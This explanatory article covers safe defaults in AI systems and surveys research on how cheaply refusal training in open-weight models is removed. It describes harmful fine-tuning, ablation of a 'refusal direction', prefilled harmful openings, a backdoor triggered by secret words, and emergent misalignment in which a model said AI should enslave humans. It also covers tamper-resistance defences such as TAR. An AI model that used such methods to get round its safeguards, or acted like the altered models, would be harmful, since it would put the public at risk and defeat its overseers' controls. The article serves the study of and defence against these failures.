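# Safe default settings in AI systems and how quickly they can be changed

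## What a safe default is and what changes it

A safe default is a configuration in which an AI system that could cause harm does not cause it unless someone changes something. Chatbots commonly ship this way. If a user asks for help with a weapon, the model declines or a separate filter blocks the answer. Programs that act on a computer for their user often ship with a rule to ask before deleting or sending anything. Most of these systems are still capable of the harmful action after the maker adds the restraint, so how much protection the restraint gives depends on how hard it is to remove, and for whom.

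In a widely discussed case, the drug-development company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used software that proposes new molecules and penalises those it predicts will be toxic. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited the company to speak about how such software could be misused. To prepare for the talk, its staff reversed that one function so that the software rewarded toxicity. The software produced 40,000 candidate molecules within hours, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), though nobody made any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, puts the computing time at under six hours.

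King's College London overstates the evidence when it describes the candidates as highly toxic. The software predicted that they would be toxic, but nobody tested them. The case does show, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, that the software was easy to redirect and that the redirected search was productive.

The software penalized toxicity because a poisonous drug is a bad drug. The researchers had not meant the penalty as a safeguard against misuse, and wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". The penalty still worked as a safe default until the people who ran the software changed it. They needed nobody's permission, and outsiders learned of the change because the researchers chose to publish. The researchers suggested that developers offer models through a public interface and release code and data only on request, which leaves the owner in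 control of changes. They also suggested a hotline to the authorities, which a colleague could use to report someone designing toxic molecules.

### Capability, disposition and configuration

A system's capability is what it can do under at least one setting, while its disposition is what it tends to do when it receives a request. The molecule generator could find molecules that score well both before and after the change, so its capability stayed the same, but its disposition was very different. Its default configuration, which included the penalty, was the state in which it ran until someone changed it.

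Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to picture because they have no single term to reverse. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any text. Developers set the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Most developers then add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that hold its knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, changes the weights again. A law firm might use it to teach a model the firm's drafting style, but someone else might use it to undo the refusals, often cheaply.

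How easily someone can remove a model's safeguards depends largely on who holds its weights. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and removing its safeguards creates an altered copy. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it only through the provider's service. The provider can add filters, which are separate programs that check requests and answers. A person who runs an open-weight model at home can choose not to install them.

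Two other parts of the configuration can be changed without changing the weights. The first is the instructions, text that the model reads before or along with the request. Some of it comes from the business that built the product and some from the user. The second is the permission mode, which applies to agents, models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or make purchases. The permission mode determines which of these actions an agent may take without asking a person.

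### Fail-safe defaults

Computer security has used the term "fail-safe defaults" for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which explains how a computer with many users can keep each of them out of the others' files, lists fail-safe defaults among eight design principles and credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The rule is to base access "on permission rather than exclusion", so a user has no access until someone grants it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can enter from the street and people inside may use only in an emergency.

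The argument for the rule is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose an administrator lists the people who may read a file and forgets one of them. That person cannot open the file and complains, and the administrator corrects the list. If the list instead names the people who may *not* read the file, anyone the administrator forgets can read it, and because everything appears to work, no one may ever notice the error.

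By this standard, refusal training is not a fail-safe default. A chatbot answers by default and declines only when a request resembles those its developers taught it to decline, so a dangerous request that nobody anticipated may well get an answer. Filters that look for forbidden topics have the same weakness. Developers have a good reason to build chatbots this way, because a general-purpose assistant that answered only permitted questions would need a list of every harmless question in advance. An agent that asks before taking any action outside an approved list comes much closer to the 1975 rule. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of requirement a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

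None of this stops a person who can rewrite the list. Many commercial systems in 1975 had features that prevented mistakes but could not keep a determined user away from anything stored on them. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that such features might make any breach likely to be deliberate, but still thought it would be wrong to say these systems provided any security. Refusal training in an open-weight model is uncomfortably similar, because the person whom the refusals should restrain also has the weights. Preventing accidents has some value, but it is less than protection, and people use the word "safeguard" for both.

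### Safe states

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with machines that can hurt people if their control systems fail. Its most widely accepted general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) begins, like the standard, with "equipment under control", which is hazardous by nature and might be a chemical plant or the trains on a line. Engineers add safety functions to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. The definitions drafted for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) describe a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved.

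A bench saw is safe when it is stopped. The 1997 draft notes that in some situations a safe state lasts only while something keeps controlling the equipment. An aircraft in flight is one example. AI systems differ in the same way. A chatbot that says nothing is safe enough in most settings, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished.

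The IEC was wary of the phrase "fail safe". It considered the idea useful for fairly simple systems whose failure modes are known, but unsuitable for the full range of equipment the standard had to cover. The second edition, published in 2010, lets designers use the concept if they meet the standard's other requirements. Large language models are not simple and their failures are not well understood, so the original reservation applies fairly strongly to them.

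The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but it doesn't cover the precautions that would stop such actions. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to its listing, and the draft scope that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment has the same exclusion. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* gives the example of a chemical reactor with a safety function that shuts off the inflow and opens the vents when the temperature climbs. An intruder who blocks the signal from the temperature sensors, or alters the program so that it skips a step, leaves the reactor without that protection.

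A little arithmetic shows why reliability figures do not carry over to this situation. Let R₀ be the risk from the unprotected equipment and P the probability that the safety function fails when the equipment needs it. Leaving aside any harm that the safety function itself might do, the remaining risk is roughly

R = P × R₀.

In the standard's most demanding class, for functions that rarely have to act, P averages less than 1 in 10,000. Fowler observes that setting P to 1 returns the risk to that of the bare equipment. An attacker who disables the function always has this effect, while random faults very rarely do. Similarly, if a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in testing, that result applies only to the model as its developer delivered it, not to an altered copy.

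### Four questions about any switch

Fail-safe defaults and safe states both determine what happens when nobody has made a choice or when a part breaks. Neither guarantees that an adversary cannot change the setting. That depends on who can change it, how much time, money and skill the change takes, whether anyone notices, and whether it can be reversed. The time, money and skill required, together with the risk of exposure, can be called switching friction. Saltzer and Schroeder addressed a version of each question in 1975, and their answers are still a good guide to the difficulties.

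Finding out who can change a default requires checking more than current permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of checking whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X. O'Hara may have no access now but be able to change the rule about who has access, or the rule about who may change that rule, and so on. Similarly, an agent that has no permission to delete files can still delete them if it can edit the settings file that forbids it. A provider can make such rules harder to change by requiring two employees to approve a change, as a bank requires two keys to open a safe-deposit box. Anyone who holds a model's weights can change its defaults without anyone else's approval.

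Security engineers call the effort needed to get around a mechanism its work factor, and they compare it with an attacker's resources. Someone who types one password every five seconds would need about 26 days nonstop to try all 456,976 (26⁴) possible four-letter passwords, while a computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker and their tools. Saltzer and Schroeder added that it can't be calculated for many mechanisms, because the only way past them is to find a flaw, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. AI safeguards include both kinds. The computing time for a round of fine-tuning can be measured, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a wording that gets past a model's refusals. Once one person publishes the altered model or the wording, everyone else can need far less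 effort to get around the safeguard.

A developer may not notice when someone changes a safe default. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet won't keep a thief out, but the thief has to wreck the cabinet, so its owner will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that computers could offer the same assurance, since a clever intruder can repair logical damage and erase the records of it. Someone who downloads a model's weights alters only a private copy, so the developer's original shows no sign of the change.

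*Can it be reversed?* Restoring a setting is usually easy. It is harder to undo what happened in the meantime or to recover anything that has left the owner's control. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a few systems that tried to control information after releasing it, which they called "putting strings on information", and judged the mechanisms rare and incomplete. A developer who publishes model weights in the ordinary way keeps no technical control over them.

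The table applies the questions to four common switches. The entries describe the usual situation, and particular products differ.

| Switch | Who can make it | Time, money and skill | Who notices | What can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining published weights | Anyone with a copy | Computing time and some technical skill, often little of either | Nobody, unless the person shares the altered copy or its output | The person can go back to the original file; nobody can recall copies already passed on |
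| A provider lifting a filter | Authorised staff of the provider, for one customer or for all | Little technical work; the effort lies in approval and in responsibility for the result | The provider, through its own records; outsiders perhaps never | The provider can restore the filter, but cannot take back answers already given |
| A changed instruction | The business that built the product, or the user, as far as the other safeguards allow | Seconds to type; sometimes a long search for wording that works | The provider of a hosted model, if it monitors use; nobody outside when the model runs privately | A new conversation or the old text restores the default; answers already given remain |
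| A changed permission mode | The person running the agent, unless an administrator has locked the setting | Seconds, and no special skill | The person who changes it; an employer only if it keeps and reads logs | The setting goes back at once; sent messages and deleted files may not |

The provider's filter is the only entry where the same organisation makes the change, can see it and can undo it. This lets providers treat customers differently, and some sell the same model with two sets of safeguards. It also means outsiders have to rely on the provider to tell them which set is running.

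A safe default can protect users even if it takes only seconds to change, because people often leave settings alone even when they have good reason to change them. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* lists unchanged factory passwords among the most common vulnerabilities and reports that they occur in critical facilities too. The same habit will keep a safe permission mode in place as long as the mode doesn't get in the user's way. This condition reflects Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that people routinely apply a protection only if it is easy to use. An agent that interrupts its user every minute gives that user a reason to find the setting and change it.

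Habit does not stop a person who has decided to remove a safeguard. Once a model's weights are published, that person needs no permission, and the developer cannot see what they do. Of the four questions, cost is the only one the developer can still influence much, and only through choices made before release.

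## How safety training works and how cheaply it is undone

Refusal training is the main safeguard a developer can build into a model before publishing its weights. Researchers have repeatedly measured what it takes to undo this training since 2023, when one team removed it from a large model for less than $200. In May 2026 a newspaper reported doing the same in under ten minutes. Removal is this quick and cheap because refusal training changes so little of the model.

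### What refusal training changes

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Learning to predict chemistry textbooks, for example, teaches it some chemistry. The resulting base model has most of the finished product's knowledge but is a poor assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

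The second stage turns the base model into an assistant, usually by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people write requests and the answers they want, and a program adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Most examples show helpful answers, and some pair a harmful request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, people or a second model trained on people's scores rate them, and the program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When a request asks how to break into a house, a polite refusal scores higher than instructions.

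A model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives the answer y to a request x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss −log p(y | x), where y is the example answer to prompt x. This loss does not measure what the model knows. When the example answer is a refusal, the loss is close to zero once the model reliably produces it, and further training on that example changes almost nothing. Training therefore does little to change the weights that would have produced the harmful answer. Developers would also hesitate to erase the underlying knowledge, since much of the chemistry needed to poison someone is also taught to pharmacy students.

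Small, controlled experiments support this account. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), which used artificial tasks so that researchers could follow what happened inside the model, reports that fine-tuning changed the pretrained capabilities only minimally, and that further training could revive a capability that seemed lost. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested three methods of safety training on artificial requests that combined a task, such as "design", with an object, such as "a cycle" or "a bomb". All three methods made small changes to the weights that sorted requests into a safe and an unsafe cluster. Jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model past its refusals, produced internal activity closer to the safe cluster, and the model then processed them as it would a safe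 request.

How far this generalises is less certain. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, cites several studies that describe fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around what a model learned in pretraining, but it also cites a case where fine-tuning added new capabilities. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds the evidence compatible with a shallow effect in selected models and warns against concluding that safety as a whole is a filter added on top. The evidence is stronger that training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place than that it changes only how the model responds.

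Because safety training comes after pretraining, it tends to leave gaps. For example, a model may refuse a request in English but answer it in another language. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares safety training to internet routing, which engineers first built without much thought for security and have been patching ever since.

### The first few words of an answer

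*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal training takes a shortcut by changing how a model begins its answer while leaving how it would continue largely unchanged.

Refusals are formulaic. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The researchers then took the base versions of both models, which had received no refusal training, and supplied the opening of a refusal for each model to continue. When the response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. Base models learn from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology nearly always goes on to decline.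 Training can therefore make a model look safe merely by making such openings more likely.

To find out whether real products take the shortcut, the researchers went through harmful answers token by token and compared the predictions of the trained model with those of its base version. They used a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

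D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) is the probability that the trained model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the probability that the base model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama and Gemma it was high at the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the two models would continue it in much the same manner.

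This means that a model can do very well in testing and still be likely to give harmful answers once something prevents it from opening with a refusal. The chance of a harmful answer is roughly the chance that the model opens with something other than a refusal, multiplied by the chance that such an opening leads to harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these chances are 80% and 90% for a base model, which gives a total of 72%. Refusal training that cuts the first number to 1% and leaves the second unchanged brings the total below 1%. Anything that then guarantees an opening other than a refusal raises the total to 90%. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer.

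The researchers found that retraining also changes the predictions for the opening tokens the most. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. An attacker has to shift only the small set of probabilities that refusal training shifted, which largely explains the low prices below.

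Ordinary training has such a shallow effect partly because people who write example answers do not naturally start helping with a burglary and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the middle of a harmful answer, so it never gets a bad score for one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point with a theorem on when the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens from one update to the next.

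The effect does not seem inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training three models in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as the standard method, summed over the answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, where the standard method's effect has mostly faded, the average measure of suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models trained in stages also held up better when someone supplied the opening of a harmful answer. However, that attack is much weaker than retraining the weights, and resistance to it does not imply resistance to retraining.

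### A direction inside the model

The second finding concerns the model's internal activity. A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates in turn. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. We can measure how far the point lies along any direction in that space, just as we can measure how far north a place is on a map.

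In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing in the internal activity of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their candidate was the difference between each model's average activity on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. When they erased this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered most of them. When they added it, models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

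Adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests, as in the yoga example, which suggests that the direction controls refusal. If the researchers had only erased it, they might have stopped refusals just by damaging the model.

The change left most abilities intact. On a broad test of knowledge, the altered version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.8%, against 79.9% for the original, and on school mathematics it scored 90.8%, against 91.2%. But scores on a test of truthfulness dropped consistently across the models, possibly because its questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse.

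The altered 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.4% of another set of requests when it was given the standard instructions its developer supplies, and to 62.9% without them. For the largest model from the Chinese Qwen family, the instructions made almost no difference (78.0% and 79.2%). Instructions can therefore act as a second safeguard in some models after the safety training has been undone, but anyone who has the weights can also leave the instructions out.

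The two explanations fit together reasonably well. Arditi and colleagues measured the direction between the end of the request and the start of the answer, just before the tokens where the shortcut operates. Both findings suggest that whether these models refuse is largely determined before they write anything of substance. A default that depends on such a small part of the system is easy to install, and it can be removed while leaving the rest of the model intact.

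Later research has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of these studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 groups of refusals, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. The groups have distinct directions, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggests a shared core. Arditi and colleagues called their own work an existence proof, and cautioned that the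 direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

A model that has stopped refusing may still carry the information that would justify a refusal, even well into a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal activity distinguishes it more clearly from harmless text, if researchers read that activity at a marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

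### What removal has cost

The first widely cited figures for the cost of undoing safety training date from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers adapt GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised the share of 330 prohibited requests that drew a fully harmful answer from 1.8% to 88.8%. (GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as fully harmful.) On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a small open-weight model, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%. Developers, by comparison, had used thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

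In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported results for the largest model in that family, which has ten times as many parameters. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered copy refused five (0.6%). On a general knowledge test, the altered copy scored 63% and the original 62%. The budget was less than $200, compared with the 20 cents above, but it covered generating the training examples as well as renting one graphics processor. Lermen and colleagues published neither the altered model nor the examples.

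In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published a method for undoing safety training that requires harmful requests but no harmful answers or further training. Applying it to a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in computing. They judged that the method made safety training only marginally easier to undo, since fine-tuning could already do it.

A month later Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, timed the removal of refusals from two sizes of Llama 3 on a single processor. Standard fine-tuning methods took five minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Newer methods took one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. Volkov reports a three- to fivefold saving, which fits the smaller model but not the larger. The smaller model's refusals could also be removed in half an hour on a free online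 service. Volkov estimates that removal took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

These prices cover computing but not the work of finding a method that succeeds. Volkov reused training examples from earlier projects and drew on several years of other people's research. The tests also mostly measure whether a model tries to answer, and Volkov points out that a model producing gibberish could score highly. At the time, Volkov had judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye.

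In 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice used a free program to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The Irish Times republished the newspaper's report in May as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). According to the report, the altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal dose of poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing toxic gas in a crowded room and generated code for stealing credit card details. Google said the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment.

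The report is a weaker measurement than the academic work because it gives examples instead of refusal rates and does not compare the altered models' abilities with those of the originals. It shows more clearly how little skill is needed. Lermen and colleagues had to build their training examples and run the fine-tuning themselves, whereas a journalist needed only a downloaded program. Money was hardly an obstacle even in 2023, so changing a model's defaults has become easier since then mainly because it takes less expertise.

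Altered copies also appear sooner after a model's release. Volkov noted that a good altered copy of the large Llama 3 took 20 days to appear in public in 2024. The developer of the program used in the newspaper's test claims to have stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared several model families in November and found that newer models are not always harder to alter than their predecessors.

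### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

Each of these teams chose its own model, method and test, so we cannot use their figures to rank models or tell whether any model resists removal of its safety training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common procedure and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the 21 were copies of one Llama model that other researchers had retrained to resist such removal.

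The team subjected every model to nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material, to represent accidents. Six used harmful material, and one disturbed the model's internal activity without changing the weights. The team ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and method, or 360 per model and 7,560 in all. Varying the settings matters because a single failed attack may mean only that the attacker chose poor ones. The team then kept the most harmful result from the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

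A language model scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the tested model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added resistance, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The average over the harmful methods in that group was 0.82 to 0.85, so the high scores did not depend on a single method. The most damaging method, which trains a model to give in to a manipulative form of request, averaged 0.84 across all models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82.

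The limit on lost ability is needed because a model can become both compliant and useless. When the researchers dropped the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, where the limit would have required it to keep about 53%. Such a model may agree to every request, but it is unlikely to help anyone carry out a difficult crime. When the knowledge score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell as much, in 79 to 89% of cases.

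The 10% limit is also useful because a safeguard that wrecked the model whenever someone removed it would be a good safeguard, but a test that ignored ability would count it as a failure. A model with such a safeguard would have scored low under this limit, but none of the 21 models did.

Qwen models that had gone through the assistant stage were somewhat harder to corrupt than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, for instance, the assistant version averaged 0.76 over the harmful methods, compared with 0.84 for the base version. Among the Llama models, the assistant versions were easier to corrupt. They refused about as often as the base versions after tampering, but seem to have written better answers to harmful requests. Training a model to be a good assistant may also make it better at helping with harmful requests once it no longer refuses them.

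The judge rates how convincing an answer is, which may differ from whether it would work, and a worst-case score of 0.74 does not mean a 74% chance of harm. The scores also depend on the judge. A second automatic judge gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant an average of 0.76 over the harmful methods, compared with 0.85 from the first, but its scores showed the same contrast between the Qwen and Llama families.

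The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes the 21 models as among the most popular open-weight models, but they include base models and five experimental variants. The main tests stopped at 8 billion parameters. Preliminary runs on two larger models gave no sign that larger models are more resistant. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same kind of attack.

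### Losing safeguards by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken safe defaults unintentionally. Besides their deliberate attacks, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers, which a company might use to make a model more helpful. One pass over one such collection raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and that of the small Llama 2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Fine-tuning on a collection of questions about images raised Llama 2's rate from 0% to 18.8%. The fine-tuned models tended to give harmful answers to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than to other requests.

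In 2023, Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons why training on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals. The model may forget its refusals as it learns something else, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness. Later work on opening tokens suggests a mechanism for both. The responses in harmless examples nearly all begin by helping, so a model trained on them becomes more likely to begin that way whatever the request.

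Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards by accident does less damage than a deliberate attack. In TamperBench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant averaged 0.35 on the harm scale after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after harmful fine-tuning. The 0.35 comes from the worst of 40 trials, so an ordinary company would usually do less harm. But while an attacker knows that the safeguards are gone, a school that has adapted a model into a tutor may go on trusting it to refuse harmful requests when it no longer does. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accordingly lists unintended loss of safeguards as an accident risk, separate from misuse.

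Mixing refusal examples into the fine-tuning data only partly prevents the loss of safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on harmless data. With 500 refusal examples added to that data, it rose to 19.7%.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. When asked open questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained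 that the flawed code was for a security class, so the cause was apparently the deception implied by the code rather than the code itself.

This differs from the loss of refusals. Betley and colleagues' model still refused most plainly harmful requests but misbehaved in response to innocent ones. Someone who tested it only with forbidden questions could easily conclude that its safe default was intact.

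Testing a model again after fine-tuning will catch many accidents if the test covers more than refusals, but it is less reliable against someone who expects the test. In a 2023 experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmfully only when a request contained a few secret words. The model gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time on the ordinary test, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% of the time when the secret words were added.

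## Attempts to make safeguards slow to remove

Fine-tuning undoes refusal training in minutes, and several research groups have tried to build safeguards that last longer. Some harden a finished model against retraining, while others keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious. The reported delays vary greatly, partly because researchers measure them against different attacks.

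### Recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure delay by counting the updates, also called steps, that an attacker's fine-tuning takes. Recovery time is the first update at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a stated threshold:

τ = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ e }.

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L for the average loss on the attacker's data, and e for the threshold. E is the average over random elements of the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to the threshold, the recovery time is infinite.

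Recovery time depends on the attack, because the attacker chooses which weights to train, which algorithm to use and how large each step is. A developer who guarantees a recovery time of 1,000 updates therefore has to show that even the fastest attack in a stated family needs that many.

Rosati and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that has a single weight, θ, which is also its output. The dangerous fact is a number y, either 1 or −1, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Each update with step size g moves θ a fraction g of the way towards y. That leaves 1 − g of the distance and (1 − g)² of the loss, so after t updates the loss is (1 − g)²ᵗ L, where L is now the loss at the start. Solving for the first t at which this is no more than e gives

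recovery time = ⌈ log(L/e) / (−2 log(1 − g)) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose that g is 0.1 and e is 0.005, and that two models were each trained on y once during their original training. The first was trained on y at the end, and its θ has moved halfway to y, so L is 0.125. The second was trained on y early, followed by many harmless examples whose answer was zero. These moved θ back almost to zero, so L is almost 0.5. The second model looks safer because its output reveals little about y. The formula gives it a recovery time of 22 updates, compared with 16 for the first model.

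Each update removes the same share of the remaining loss, 19% in this case, so a starting loss four times as high gains the defender only six updates. The attacker's step size matters much more. With a step size of 0.5, the safer-looking model recovers in 4 updates instead of 22, so the defender can guarantee at most 4 updates against attackers who can choose that step size.

The formula explains why testing a released model for harmful answers is a poor guide to its tamper resistance. Such a test measures the attacker's starting point but does not measure how fast they can progress from it. The formula will not predict how long a real model resists tampering, because a real model's loss does not shrink at a constant rate. Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of training order in a small language model with 160 million parameters. They moved a fixed block of training on a target task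 to different points in a stream of ordinary text, and recovery tended to be faster when the block came later.

### Training against simulated attacks

Developers can simulate fine-tuning attacks before release and train a model to resist them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduces a method for doing this called TAR (tampering attack resistance). It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. In each of 750 rounds, a program simulates attacks that fine-tune the model on dangerous material for 64 updates and measures how much they achieve. It then adjusts the model's pre-attack weights so that the same attacks would achieve less.

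Working out exactly how a change to the original weights would alter the end of a 64-step attack may not be feasible. TAR uses an approximation: it treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, and adjusts the weights as though that shift would stay the same. The full objective is to minimise

λ₁ E[R(attack(θ))] + λ₂ K(θ),

where R is low when the attacked model remains ignorant or unhelpful, and K is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as before. The two λs set how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

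The choice of R was crucial. The researchers had more success rewarding uncertainty than maximizing the attacker's loss. An R that rewards uncertainty leads the model to spread its probability over many possible next tokens after an attack, and by the end of training it obstructed the simulated attacks from start to finish. When R maximized the attacker's loss instead, the loss rose sharply over the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell, much as the higher starting loss soon wore off in the one-weight example.

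Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but require expert knowledge close to that needed for weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different attacks, which ran for 500 updates by default. The best rival method scored 29.9% before the attacks and 61.3% after. The TAR models for chemistry and cybersecurity stayed below 29% after the attacks.

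These gains came with a considerable loss of useful ability. Scores on other subjects fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and in the biosecurity case from 67.3% to 54.7%. The average over 26 attacks also can't serve as a guarantee, since an attacker will use whichever works best. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted less consistently when the attacker trained only a small set of added weights or used some step sizes unlike those in the rehearsals.

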